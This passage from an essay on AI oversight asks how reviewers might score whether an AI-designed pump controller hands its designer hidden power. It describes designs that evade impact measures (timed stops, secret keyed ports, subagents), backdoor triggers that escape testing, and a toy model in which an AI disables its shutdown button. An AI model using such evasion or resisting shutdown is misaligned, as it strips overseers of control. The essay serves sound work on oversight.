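Another approach is to measure what happens to the pump. Armstrong and a co-author had earlier proposed describing the world by billions of features and penalising an AI for shifting them. *Low impact agency* lists air pressure in Dhaka, brightness at the poles and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. A subagent doesn't help the AI avoid this penalty, because a shift counts whoever causes it. This is why the top row of the table has a "no". However, Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that even this kind of penalty vanishes under one-step inaction.

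For the pump, the reviewer could compare the probabilities of the three end-of-year conditions with those under the sealed controller, and take the largest difference in probability for any set of these conditions. The fifth design in the table, the economy controller, is benign. It has no port, and it switches the pump to a slower speed by the end of the year because demand for water is lower then.

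| Controller | Option score (POWER) | Change in outcome if the designer sends nothing | Largest change the designer could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open port | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Timed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome measure in the last column detects both the port and the timed stop. It follows the same idea as Oberman's measure of an advisor's power. Here it equals the worst-case option score, which is why that version of the score also detects the timed controller. But the economy controller also scores 1, because an outcome measure penalises every difference from the baseline, including one the company may be buying the design to get.

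To avoid this, someone has to decide which differences matter. *Low impact agency* gives an example of how badly an automatic choice can go wrong. An AI's actions might unbalance the Earth very slightly and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Even lifting a finger can unpredictably change the weather and, through it, who is born. The paper therefore recommends counting only predictable effects, but then the result depends on whose predictions the reviewer uses.

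Outcome measures can also reward a design for undoing its own benefits, as with the agent that rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. A new controller that prevented burst pipes would score better if it then brought bursts back to their old rate.

The two middle columns are more useful together than the last one alone. The option score flags the open port, and the change with no messages flags the timed and economy controllers. An engineer can then ask why the pump will stop in one case and slow down in the other. This still takes human judgement, but only about what the controller will do by itself, which is a much shorter list than everything the designer might do later. The method works only if the engineer can predict the controller's behaviour and the comparison runs past the stopping date.

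#### Treating the designer and its products as one agent

The remaining idea is to count the powers of everything the designer has built along with its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a step in this direction. It describes an AI with five objectives in strict order of priority, starting with deference to people and ending with its task. The AI can create a subagent through an action called "spawn". The description of the world then includes every active subagent, and each must inherit the same five objectives.

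The model works because "spawn" is labelled, whereas a reviewer looking at an unlabelled pump controller has to decide whether it is a subagent, a tool or a boulder. People are a problem too, because, as *Low impact agency* points out, an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building anything. If the designer convinces an engineer to stop the pump in March, the reviewer can hardly count the engineer as part of the designer.

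In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reader compared this to parents whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on many things, including the child's age, and the reader doubted that a simple formula could replace the complicated rules people use. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction in measuring impact. He may be right about an agent that limits its own effects, but a reviewer who adds up the powers of a designer and its products needs a rule for what to include.

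A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that nobody has to identify subagents. The developers could add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent exists. Releasing a subagent would change that state, while waiting would not, so the measure would penalize the release. Armstrong answered that this penalty would be enough only if it exceeded the penalty for other useful plans. For designs, the suggestion would also bring back the problem with outcome measures, because a useful controller changes the starting state too.

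Instead of measuring what a subagent can do, the reviewer could try to prove that it will never misbehave. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide this for every agent and environment. The same argument applies to a controller that runs another program and stops the pump if that program finishes. A method that always predicted whether the pump would stop would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A real controller has finite memory, so the question can be answered in principle, but even 300 bits allow more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

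Nayebi instead proposes checking a fixed number of steps, and claims this is efficient. Like a fixed waiting period, this fails if the designer knows the number and sets the stop for after the last step checked.

The paper's guarantee for agents with subagents also doesn't cover long delays. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is more than the sum of the weights on the first four objectives. The first three weights are each larger than the fourth, so B is more than four times the fourth weight. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, so the conditions can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 1/9. With a discount factor that low, a stop ten steps away has less than one three-billionth of the weight of a stop now.

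### Selection for low scores

The blind spot is an error in the score, and it becomes more serious when people use the score to choose between designs. A design can score low either because it gives the designer few options or because the score misses the options it gives.

Suppose every draft has an open port and a true score of 0.25. The reviewer's estimates are right on average, but they have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The company accepts any draft the reviewer scores below 0.1.

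| Drafts scored | Chance that at least one scores below 0.1 | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 100 drafts, the company will almost certainly find one that passes. The winning draft will typically look as safe as the sealed controller, even though it still has a port that can stop the pump.

Real drafts would differ in their true scores, so picking the one with the lowest estimate would help somewhat. If the true scores vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of 100 estimates averages about −0.03. That draft's true score averages 0.19, so only a fifth of its apparent advantage is real.

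Scoring the chosen draft again, with fresh errors, would expose most of these mistakes. In the first example, that draft would have only a 7% chance of passing again. The reviewer could also cap the number of drafts, or make the passing limit stricter as that number grows.

None of this helps with the timed controller, because it scores zero on every repetition. Suppose 100 drafts include 90 with open ports, nine sealed controllers and one timed controller, and the reviewer scores them all without error. Picking a draft at random would select the timed controller one time in 100. Picking at random among the ten lowest-scoring drafts would select it one time in ten, so using the score makes the bad outcome ten times as likely.

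That happens without the designer intending it. A designer that wants the pump stopped and knows the formula can submit the timed controller every time. Armstrong expects capable agents to be good at this kind of search, because he had found programs that evade the penalty in simple cases himself, and an intelligent agent would have many more actions to choose from. The agent also only needs a lower penalty than it would otherwise incur for getting the job done, not a penalty of zero.

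Keeping the formula secret would help for a while. But if the company sends rejected designs back for revision, or a developer trains the AI on which designs passed, the AI can learn what passes without seeing the formula, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If designs with ports keep failing and designs with built-in behaviour keep passing, the AI will tend to produce more designs with built-in behaviour, including some that do things the company would never have approved.

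## Separating the designer's gain from everyone else's

The timed controller shows that a harmful design can have a low score. A harmless design can also have a high score, because useful things tend to give many people more options. If an AI designs a cheaper computer chip that anyone can buy, then hospitals, rival companies and the AI can all do more. A reviewer who rejected every design with a positive score would lose much of the benefit of AI-made designs.

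Subtracting other people's gain from the designer's can hide a danger. Suppose a design gives the water company's operators a port on one pump and gives the designer a port on another. Both sides gain 1/4, so the difference is zero, even though the designer can now stop a pump it couldn't control before. The reviewer needs both gains, and each side's gain depends on what the other side does.

### One port, two users

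The earlier calculations for the open port assumed that only the designer sends messages to it. Now suppose the operators have goals independent of the designer's, and each side gives every pump condition a random reward between 0 and 1.

If only the operators can use the port, they choose their favourite condition and have a POWER of 3/4. Their choice doesn't depend on what the designer wants, so the designer gets an average reward of 1/2, the same as with the sealed controller. The option score is therefore 0, and only the operators benefit. If the designer can always overrule the operators, the designer has a POWER of 3/4 and the operators have 1/2.

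If the designer and the operators can both send messages and only the last one before a deadline counts, their POWER depends on q, the probability that the designer's message is last. The designer has a POWER of 1/2 + q/4 and the operators have 3/4 − q/4. The score is q/4, so the port stays under a limit of 0.1 as long as q is below 0.4. A controller that always lets the operators send the last message would keep the port useful and reduce the score to zero, provided that the designer can't impersonate the operators or persuade them.

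These figures also depend on how the two sets of goals are related. In the table, "opposed" means that each side's reward is 1 minus the other's.

| Who decides | Independent goals: designer, operators | Opposed goals: designer, operators | Identical goals: designer, operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (sealed) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Operators | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
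| Designer | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |

When the designer and the operators have identical goals, the designer gains 0.25 from a port it can't use, because the operators do what it would have done. For a reviewer who cares about control, this gain is a false alarm. The reviewer can avoid it by subtracting what the designer would get if it sent nothing. When the operators decide, that amount is also 0.75, so the difference is zero.

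### Power depends on everyone's strategy

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). In their model, each player privately learns its own goal, and then all the players act at once. A strategy says what a player does for each goal it might have. If σ is the full list of strategies, then

POWERᵢ(σ) = average over i's goals of [max over i's actions of i's expected reward when the others follow σ]

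Turner came to see the other players' actual strategies as part of the situation, much as the current state is for a single agent. He had first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't quite right. For the pump, that earlier definition would mean always assuming operators who know what the designer wants and try to prevent it, as in the "opposed" columns.

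Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The sum of the players' POWER is then at least c:

Σᵢ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The best reward a player could get against the others' strategies is at least what it actually gets. Since the actual rewards add up to c, the best ones add up to at least c, and to more than c whenever some player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

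Suppose the company wants the pump on, the designer wants it off, and whoever succeeds gets a reward of 1. Each side controls a two-way switch and can't see the other's. The pump runs only if the switches match. If both sides always leave their switches up, the pump runs, but the designer could stop it by moving its switch down. Each side therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both set their switches by tossing a coin, neither can get an expected reward above 1/2, and the total falls to 1. The company has halved the designer's POWER by being less predictable, without changing the controller.

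As players get better at using their opportunities, one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss, which Stavrianos calls power-scarcity. He and Turner suspected that this scarcity disappears when the players share the same rewards. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes a more general relationship with shared and opposed goals at its two ends. The pump table is consistent with this hypothesis, since the two POWER figures for a working port add up to 1 with opposed goals, 1.25 with independent goals and 1.5 with identical ones.

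The researcher Adam Shimi commented that the theorem seemed obvious, and that the definition creates a new problem because someone has to predict what the other players will do. The second complaint is more serious for a reviewer, because the designer's score depends on how carefully the company's engineers will behave, and they may behave differently with the new controller than with the old one.

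Turner also pointed out that the definition leaves out the value of committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who convincingly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so committing first can be as valuable as moving last. A designer could similarly write a controller that stops the pump for good if anyone disconnects its port, which would give the company a strong reason to leave the port alone.

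#### Empowerment with interference

An agent's empowerment also changes when other agents act. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and other agents' actions as noise. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its own channel capacity by changing how it varies its actions.

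Suppose the designer's command to the pump takes effect half the time, and otherwise the operators pick one of the three conditions at random. The designer's score in POWER drops by half, from 1/4 to 1/8, while its score in bits drops much further, from 1.58 to 0.33. If the operators always send "normal" instead, the score in POWER is still 1/8, but the score in bits is 0.58, because predictable interference hides less of the designer's signal.

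Shah and colleagues tested their method on two simulated pendulums whose tips were connected by an elastic tendon. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright and restrain the other. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent worked to empower the other instead, the second got upright in many cases where it couldn't have done so alone. The same tendon could therefore produce dominance, cooperation or help, and a reviewer couldn't tell which to expect from a drawing of the tendon alone.

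### Scoring what people can do

The designer's gain matters mostly because it might leave people with fewer options, so the reviewer could measure people's options directly. Heitzig and Potham have developed the most detailed method for this, in their 2025 paper and in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They propose it as an objective for an AI to pursue, so a reviewer would have to adapt it to test designs.

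Their method starts with the capability-based measure of individual power, in bits. It then combines the power Iₕ of each person h into a total for everyone:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × Iₕ), with the sum running over all people h

The number ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Suppose ξ = 1, as in the 2025 paper, and two people have 1 bit of power each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P = 0. If one of them loses their only choice, that person contributes 1 to the sum, and P stays below 0 however much power the other gains. With ξ = 2, the same loss outweighs any gains by three other people who start with 1 bit each.

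The 2026 paper then combines these totals over time and over uncertain futures, in a way that favours steady, predictable power over the same amount in bursts. The AI chooses actions with higher totals more often, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it might sacrifice them.

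#### Possible goals or actual ones

The method considers all the goals people might have instead of trying to infer the ones they do have. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change, that different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and that predictions about goals are always uncertain. For example, an operator who runs the pump at night may want cheap electricity or a full tank by morning, and a controller built around the wrong guess could remove the option that matters to the operator. Considering all possible goals also means the method doesn't need data about each person.

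The choice has a drawback, as the pump example shows. Suppose ten households can each choose whether to draw water whenever the pump is running, at either speed. One operator may want the pump to run normally, run slowly or stop. With the sealed controller, each household has 1 bit and the operator has 0, so the sum is 10 × 1/2 + 1 = 6. The table gives the change in P for other cases, with ξ = 1, the exponent ζ = 2 and no discounting.

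| Controller and what happens | Change in human power (bits) |
|---|---|
| Port for the operator only, who is equally likely to want each condition | −0.27 |
| Port for the operator only, who could stop the pump but never does | +0.17 |
| Open port, and the designer keeps the pump running normally | 0 |
| Open port, and the designer stops the pump | −0.87 |
| Timed controller, after its date | −0.87 |
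| Economy controller, which slows the pump when demand is low | 0 |

This method gives a bad score to the timed controller, whose option score is zero, but not to the economy controller, though a measure of changed outcomes would flag both. Catching the timed controller is an advantage over the methods in the last section, because stopping the pump takes a choice away from people no matter who or what stops it.

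But the first row shows the problem with ignoring people's actual goals. The operator's gain doesn't make up for the households' loss, because the method assumes that the operator wants the pump stopped one time in three. The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the AI starts with no view about people's goals and gradually gives more weight to those that fit their behaviour.

Irrelevant goals can distort this score too, as the indicator lights did earlier. If the timed controller came with three lights for every household, and each pattern of lights counted as a goal, human power after the pump stopped would be about 1.4 bits higher than with the sealed controller. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective could game its own list of goals. They don't claim that any of their measures is safe to use as an objective.

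#### When helping one person hurts another

A conflict like the one between the operator and the households also occurs in simulations. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then compared the bystander's influence over its own future with its influence when the assistant acted at random. They tested each type of assistant on 100 random layouts and counted those in which the bystander lost influence.

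| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander shut in a corner because the user had no reason to go there. The researchers think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. Their definition of disempowerment includes any loss, however small, so these percentages don't show how much the bystanders lost.

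The results give some support to Heitzig and Potham's preference for possible goals, but only for the two more capable assistants, since the differences in the first two rows weren't statistically significant. They also show why a reviewer should count people besides the customer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. Nobody has a neutral way to weight the two people's empowerment, and the pump's reviewer would have the same problem with operators and households.

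### Side effects of empowering people

Heitzig and Potham describe several unwelcome things that an AI with their objective might do. Most of these come from reasoning about simple situations. Their one experiment, in the 2025 paper, placed a robot and a person behind a locked door on a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without ever guessing where the person wanted to go. That is encouraging, but an experiment with one person can't reveal side effects involving relations between people.

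One such side effect is manipulation. In a drought, each household might save water only if it expects its neighbours to do the same. An AI could exaggerate how much the neighbours are saving, so that everyone saves and the supply lasts. Measured human power would then rise because people believed something false. A pump controller that displayed invented figures could also get a better human-power score than an honest one. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between how people expect each other to behave and how the AI predicts they will.

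The AI would also tend to protect itself. In a toy model where people have one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it, the AI usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often, or thinks they depend too much on its help. Its reason to refuse to pause grows stronger as it becomes more useful.

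The side effect most closely related to the option score is growing inequality between people and AI systems. An AI might do research and share all its findings, but some of them might make sense only to the AI. People would then gain a little power, while the AI would gain much more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain too. It seems more worrying for a reviewer, because whether people keep their gain may depend on how the AI uses its added power.

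### Which unknowns remain

Calculating a human-power score doesn't require a list of the designer's possible goals, but it does require knowing what the designer will do, since the same open port changes human power by 0 or by −0.87 depending on the designer's messages. Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't have this problem when it evaluates its own plans, because it chooses them. A reviewer would have to predict the designer's behaviour, which would probably require assumptions about the designer's goals.

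The alternative is to assume the worst, as the 2025 paper does in one place by modelling people who plan for the most harmful action the AI hasn't ruled out. That gives the AI a reason to make binding promises, such as a promise to label its buttons correctly. The paper then calculates people's power from what the AI will actually do, but a reviewer could use the worst case there too. This would sort the controllers roughly as a sensible engineer would, with the open-port, keyed-port and timed controllers each reducing people's power by about 0.9 bits and the sealed and economy controllers not reducing it at all.

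The reviewer would still have to find the keyed port, examine what happens after the date of the timed stop, and list what the designer can do. As with the option score, an incomplete list could make the result too high or too low. The reviewer would also have to model how people behave and decide who counts. That may be easier than working out the goals of an unfamiliar AI, because the reviewer can at least ask the people who use the water.

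## Estimating the score by experiment

Only three conditions of the pump matter, so a reviewer can calculate its option scores by hand. For a controller on a real network, the reviewer would have to estimate the score by watching what agents manage to do with the design. Researchers have measured agents' options this way in small mazes and, more recently, on imitation websites.

### Maps of POWER in a shared maze

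Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER for two agents in a small maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The maze has 31 cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. The researchers gave the two agents random, unrelated goals. The simulated human learned the best plan for its goal before the AI had learned anything. The researchers then held that plan fixed while the AI learned its own best plan in response. They averaged over many pairs of goals to get each agent's POWER at every joint position.

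The human had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. With a discount rate γ of 0.1, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, so positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human, even though their goals were unrelated.

The researchers then changed one rule so that the agents could no longer occupy the same cell. This is the closest their work comes to comparing a design with a baseline.

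| Rule | Correlation, short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Correlation, far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The new rule brought short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together, because both agents lost options when they stood side by side. It pushed far-sighted agents' interests further apart, because the AI could now shut the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest where it could do this. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9, so a reviewer who tested only short-sighted agents would have concluded that the rule reduced conflict.

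The simulated human never adapts to the AI, which probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. The method also requires computing the best plan for every goal from every position, which is feasible for 961 positions but not for a real control network.

### Measuring influence from text

Agents built on language models read and write text, and the same situation can appear in many different wordings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced a method called EELMA that estimates empowerment from records of such agents at work. It has five steps:

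1. The researchers let an agent attempt many tasks and save what it saw and did at each step.
2. From these records they take an observation, the action that followed it, and another observation from a random number of steps later.
3. A language model turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Different descriptions of the same situation should get similar numbers.
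4. Neural networks learn to pick the real later observation out of a batch of 256, most of which come from other records. They do this with the first observation alone, and again with the action as well.
5. The method subtracts the first set of scores from the second and averages the differences. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the agent's actions have a lot of influence.

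The result approximates what the researchers call effective empowerment:

average of log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

Suppose each command to the open port has a permanent result. An agent that sends all three equally often has the full 1.58 bits calculated earlier. If the agent sends "normal" 90% of the time and the other two commands 5% each, the figure drops to 0.57 bits. If it always sends "normal", the figure is 0, although the port hasn't changed.

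#### Tests on two puzzles

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two puzzles simple enough that they could also calculate the answer by counting. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct counts.

The researchers then had a language model reword the observations. Direct counting treats each new wording as a new state, and its typical error in Gridworld was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

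The figures depended heavily on the agent. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in Gridworld fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Agents also fell further short of the theoretical maximum as the puzzles got harder.

#### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The researchers tested four models on four kinds of site. On three kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment tended to do better at the tasks, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, so comparisons between different kinds of system look much less reliable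 than comparisons within one kind.

The researchers also used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service requests with software tools. In its airline tasks, three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, which matched the order of their performance. In the retail tasks, the order was reversed. All three models failed almost every task, and the smaller ones made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. EELMA counted this variety as influence. A pump controller that repeated every message back to its sender could score high for the same reason, even if the messages never affected the pump.

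On the imitation of Reddit, one model left the test environment in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment without helping it complete its tasks. Song and colleagues regard the estimate as inflated, but a reviewer looking for unintended reach would want a measurement to detect these exits.

Their login experiment comes closest to showing what happens when an agent gains new options. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure gives some idea of the method's error. EELMA still identified the moment of access without any information that logging in mattered. But the experiment compared different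 actions within one world, without a baseline.

### What an agent does and what it could do

EELMA measures the influence that the tested model exercises. A stronger model, or the same model with different aims, could have much more. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, offer terms that make the difference precise:

- Objective empowerment uses the way the environment really responds to each action.
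- Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about how it responds.
- True empowerment is what the agent can actually do.

They also separate potential empowerment, which assumes the agent can choose any mixture of actions, from actual empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can check a cue that shows which arm contains cheese. Its subjective empowerment is 1 bit before it checks and 1.58 bits afterwards, because it can now tell where each arm leads. If it always wants the cheese, its actual empowerment is 0 throughout, because its preference leaves it only one choice at each step.

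The keyed-port controller is simple enough that every column can be filled in by hand. All figures are in bits, and the first three columns give potential empowerment.

| Who is sending messages | Objective | Subjective | True | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who has never heard of the port | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The designer, which has the key but always sends "normal" | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
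| The designer, after the company has secretly changed the key | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer wants the figure in the third column, but Wilson and colleagues say they have no operational definition of true empowerment. EELMA's figure belongs in the last column because it depends on the tested agent's own behaviour, so a designer that did not use its port during testing would score zero.

Giving the agent different goals helps, because an agent that stops the pump in one run and slows it in the next reveals more of what it can do. Song and colleagues varied their agents' goals for this reason, although the goals aren't used in the calculation.

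### A proposed test with stand-in agents

A reviewer could use random goals more directly in the following proposed test, which no published study appears to have tried on a design.

1. The reviewer builds two simulations that are identical except that one contains the new design and the other contains the baseline.
2. The reviewer lists goals that are easy to check at the end of a run, such as "the pump is stopped on the last day".
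3. For each run, the reviewer draws one goal at random and gives it to a stand-in, which is an AI agent playing the part of the designer.
4. The stand-in gets everything the designer might have, including the source code, the design notes and any keys the reviewer has found.
5. The reviewer counts the successes in each simulation and subtracts the baseline's success rate from the design's.

Suppose the design is the open-port controller, the baseline is the sealed one, and the three goals are for the pump to end up running normally, running slowly or stopped. The reviewer runs each simulation 300 times. With the sealed controller, the stand-in succeeds in 96 runs (32%), only because the goal is "normal" in about a third of them. With the open port, it succeeds in 237 (79%). The estimated score is 0.79 − 0.32 = 0.47.

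If p₁ and p₀ are the two success rates and n is the number of runs in each simulation, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

Here the margin is 0.07, so the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.54. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take nearly 15,000 runs in each simulation. Using each goal exactly 100 times takes less computation and reduces the margin to about 0.05, because it removes chance variation from the baseline.

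A designer that used the port perfectly would score 0.67, as in the earlier calculation for goals that value a single condition. The interval doesn't include 0.67 because it allows only for chance variation between runs, not for a stand-in that is worse than the designer at using the port.

### Why rare triggers escape the test

Suppose the reviewer tests the keyed controller without having found the key, and gives the stand-in only the goals "slow" and "stop". The stand-in fails in all 300 runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs with no successes, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which here is 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

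That conclusion is correct for the stand-in but can't be applied to the designer. Suppose one message in a million opens the port and the stand-in tries 50 new messages in each run. Over 300 runs it makes 15,000 guesses and has a 1.5% chance of finding the right one. The designer knows the message and succeeds every time. The rule of three is valid only if the test runs are a fair sample of later use, and here they aren't, because the designer can choose the one message that the runs missed.

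The login experiment shows the same problem with real models. GPT-4o-mini never logged in across 182 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on its success rate. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory, it failed on all 20 runs.

More runs are therefore a poor way to find a rare trigger. The reviewer would do better to search the code for the trigger and give it to the stand-in, though this doesn't work for undetectable backdoors. The timed controller goes undetected for a different reason. If the simulation runs past the controller's date, the controller satisfies "stop" instead of "normal", so the stand-in's success rate stays at one in three.

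### When the designer is stronger than the stand-in

A test can understate what even the model it uses can do if the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is too small. "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the company Irregular, also says that evaluators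 need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

AISI points out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In a test with a small budget, a port that takes hundreds of steps to use could therefore get an option score of zero, while a simpler and less harmful port scores highly. A designer could lower its score by making its port laborious to use.

A model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory, also affects the result. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five models and says that published scores mix up what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses large budgets and repeated attempts but only one scaffold, and calls its results a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that omits these details is really a claim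 about a testing configuration. A reviewer should therefore report the stand-in, its scaffold and its budget along with the score.

Tests can also overstate what models can do. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which examines 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, finds that a single attempt by a single model misses much of what existing models can achieve, but simply combining results across models or attempts can overstate it, because some successes are noise. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a benchmark. To find the upper limit of what agents can do, it recommends a few well-resourced runs in which people help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. For the pump, this could mean a few long runs with an engineer on hand to restart a crashed simulation.

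Most of this evidence shows how much more the same model can do with better support, but not how much a stronger designer would add. This omission can make an option score too high or too low, because a stronger designer would change the options available both with the design and without it.

| Agent | Success with the baseline | Success with the open port | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 32% | 79% | 0.47 |
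| Stronger designer with no other way to reach the pump | 33% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Stronger designer that can already control the pump through an old server | 100% | 100% | 0 |

One partial check is to repeat the test with larger budgets and stronger stand-ins. If the score is still changing, the test hasn't reached its limit. A steady score is weaker evidence that it has. A reviewer who tested "The Last Ones" at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks and stopped just short of the budget at which models began to succeed.

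### Using the result

The result works reasonably well for ranking similar designs if the reviewer uses the same stand-in, budget and goals for each. Detecting small differences still takes many runs. If the stand-in succeeds 79% of the time with one design and 74% with another, 300 runs of each give an interval of −0.02 to 0.12 for the difference, so the true order could be reversed.

More runs won't settle every comparison, because the ranking of Tarsney's veto and nudge controllers depends on the goals. If each goal is to end in one particular condition, a perfect stand-in succeeds 50% of the time with the veto controller and 60% with the nudge controller. If each goal is to avoid one condition, it succeeds 100% of the time with the veto controller and 80% with the nudge controller.

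The test is best suited to flagging designs for redesign. If the stand-in stops the pump, the reviewer has a record of the messages it sent, and the engineers can close that route or decide to keep it. A stronger designer with the same access could probably do at least as much. The alarm may be false in the sense that the designer already had another way to stop the pump, but the route the stand-in found still exists.

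A fixed limit is much harder to justify, because approval depends on low scores being reliable. The keyed controller would pass any limit if the stand-in lacked the key. A design's score may also change when the reviewer switches to a better stand-in, so a limit would have to specify the stand-in and its budget.

The case for a limit is better when the designer is a small specialised model and the reviewer can use a much stronger stand-in with the same information. Even then, the reviewer should compare the limit with the top of the interval. If the limit is 0.1, an estimate of 0.06 from 300 runs in each simulation isn't low enough, because the interval extends to about 0.14. Bringing the top of the interval down to the limit would take about 1,100 runs in each simulation.
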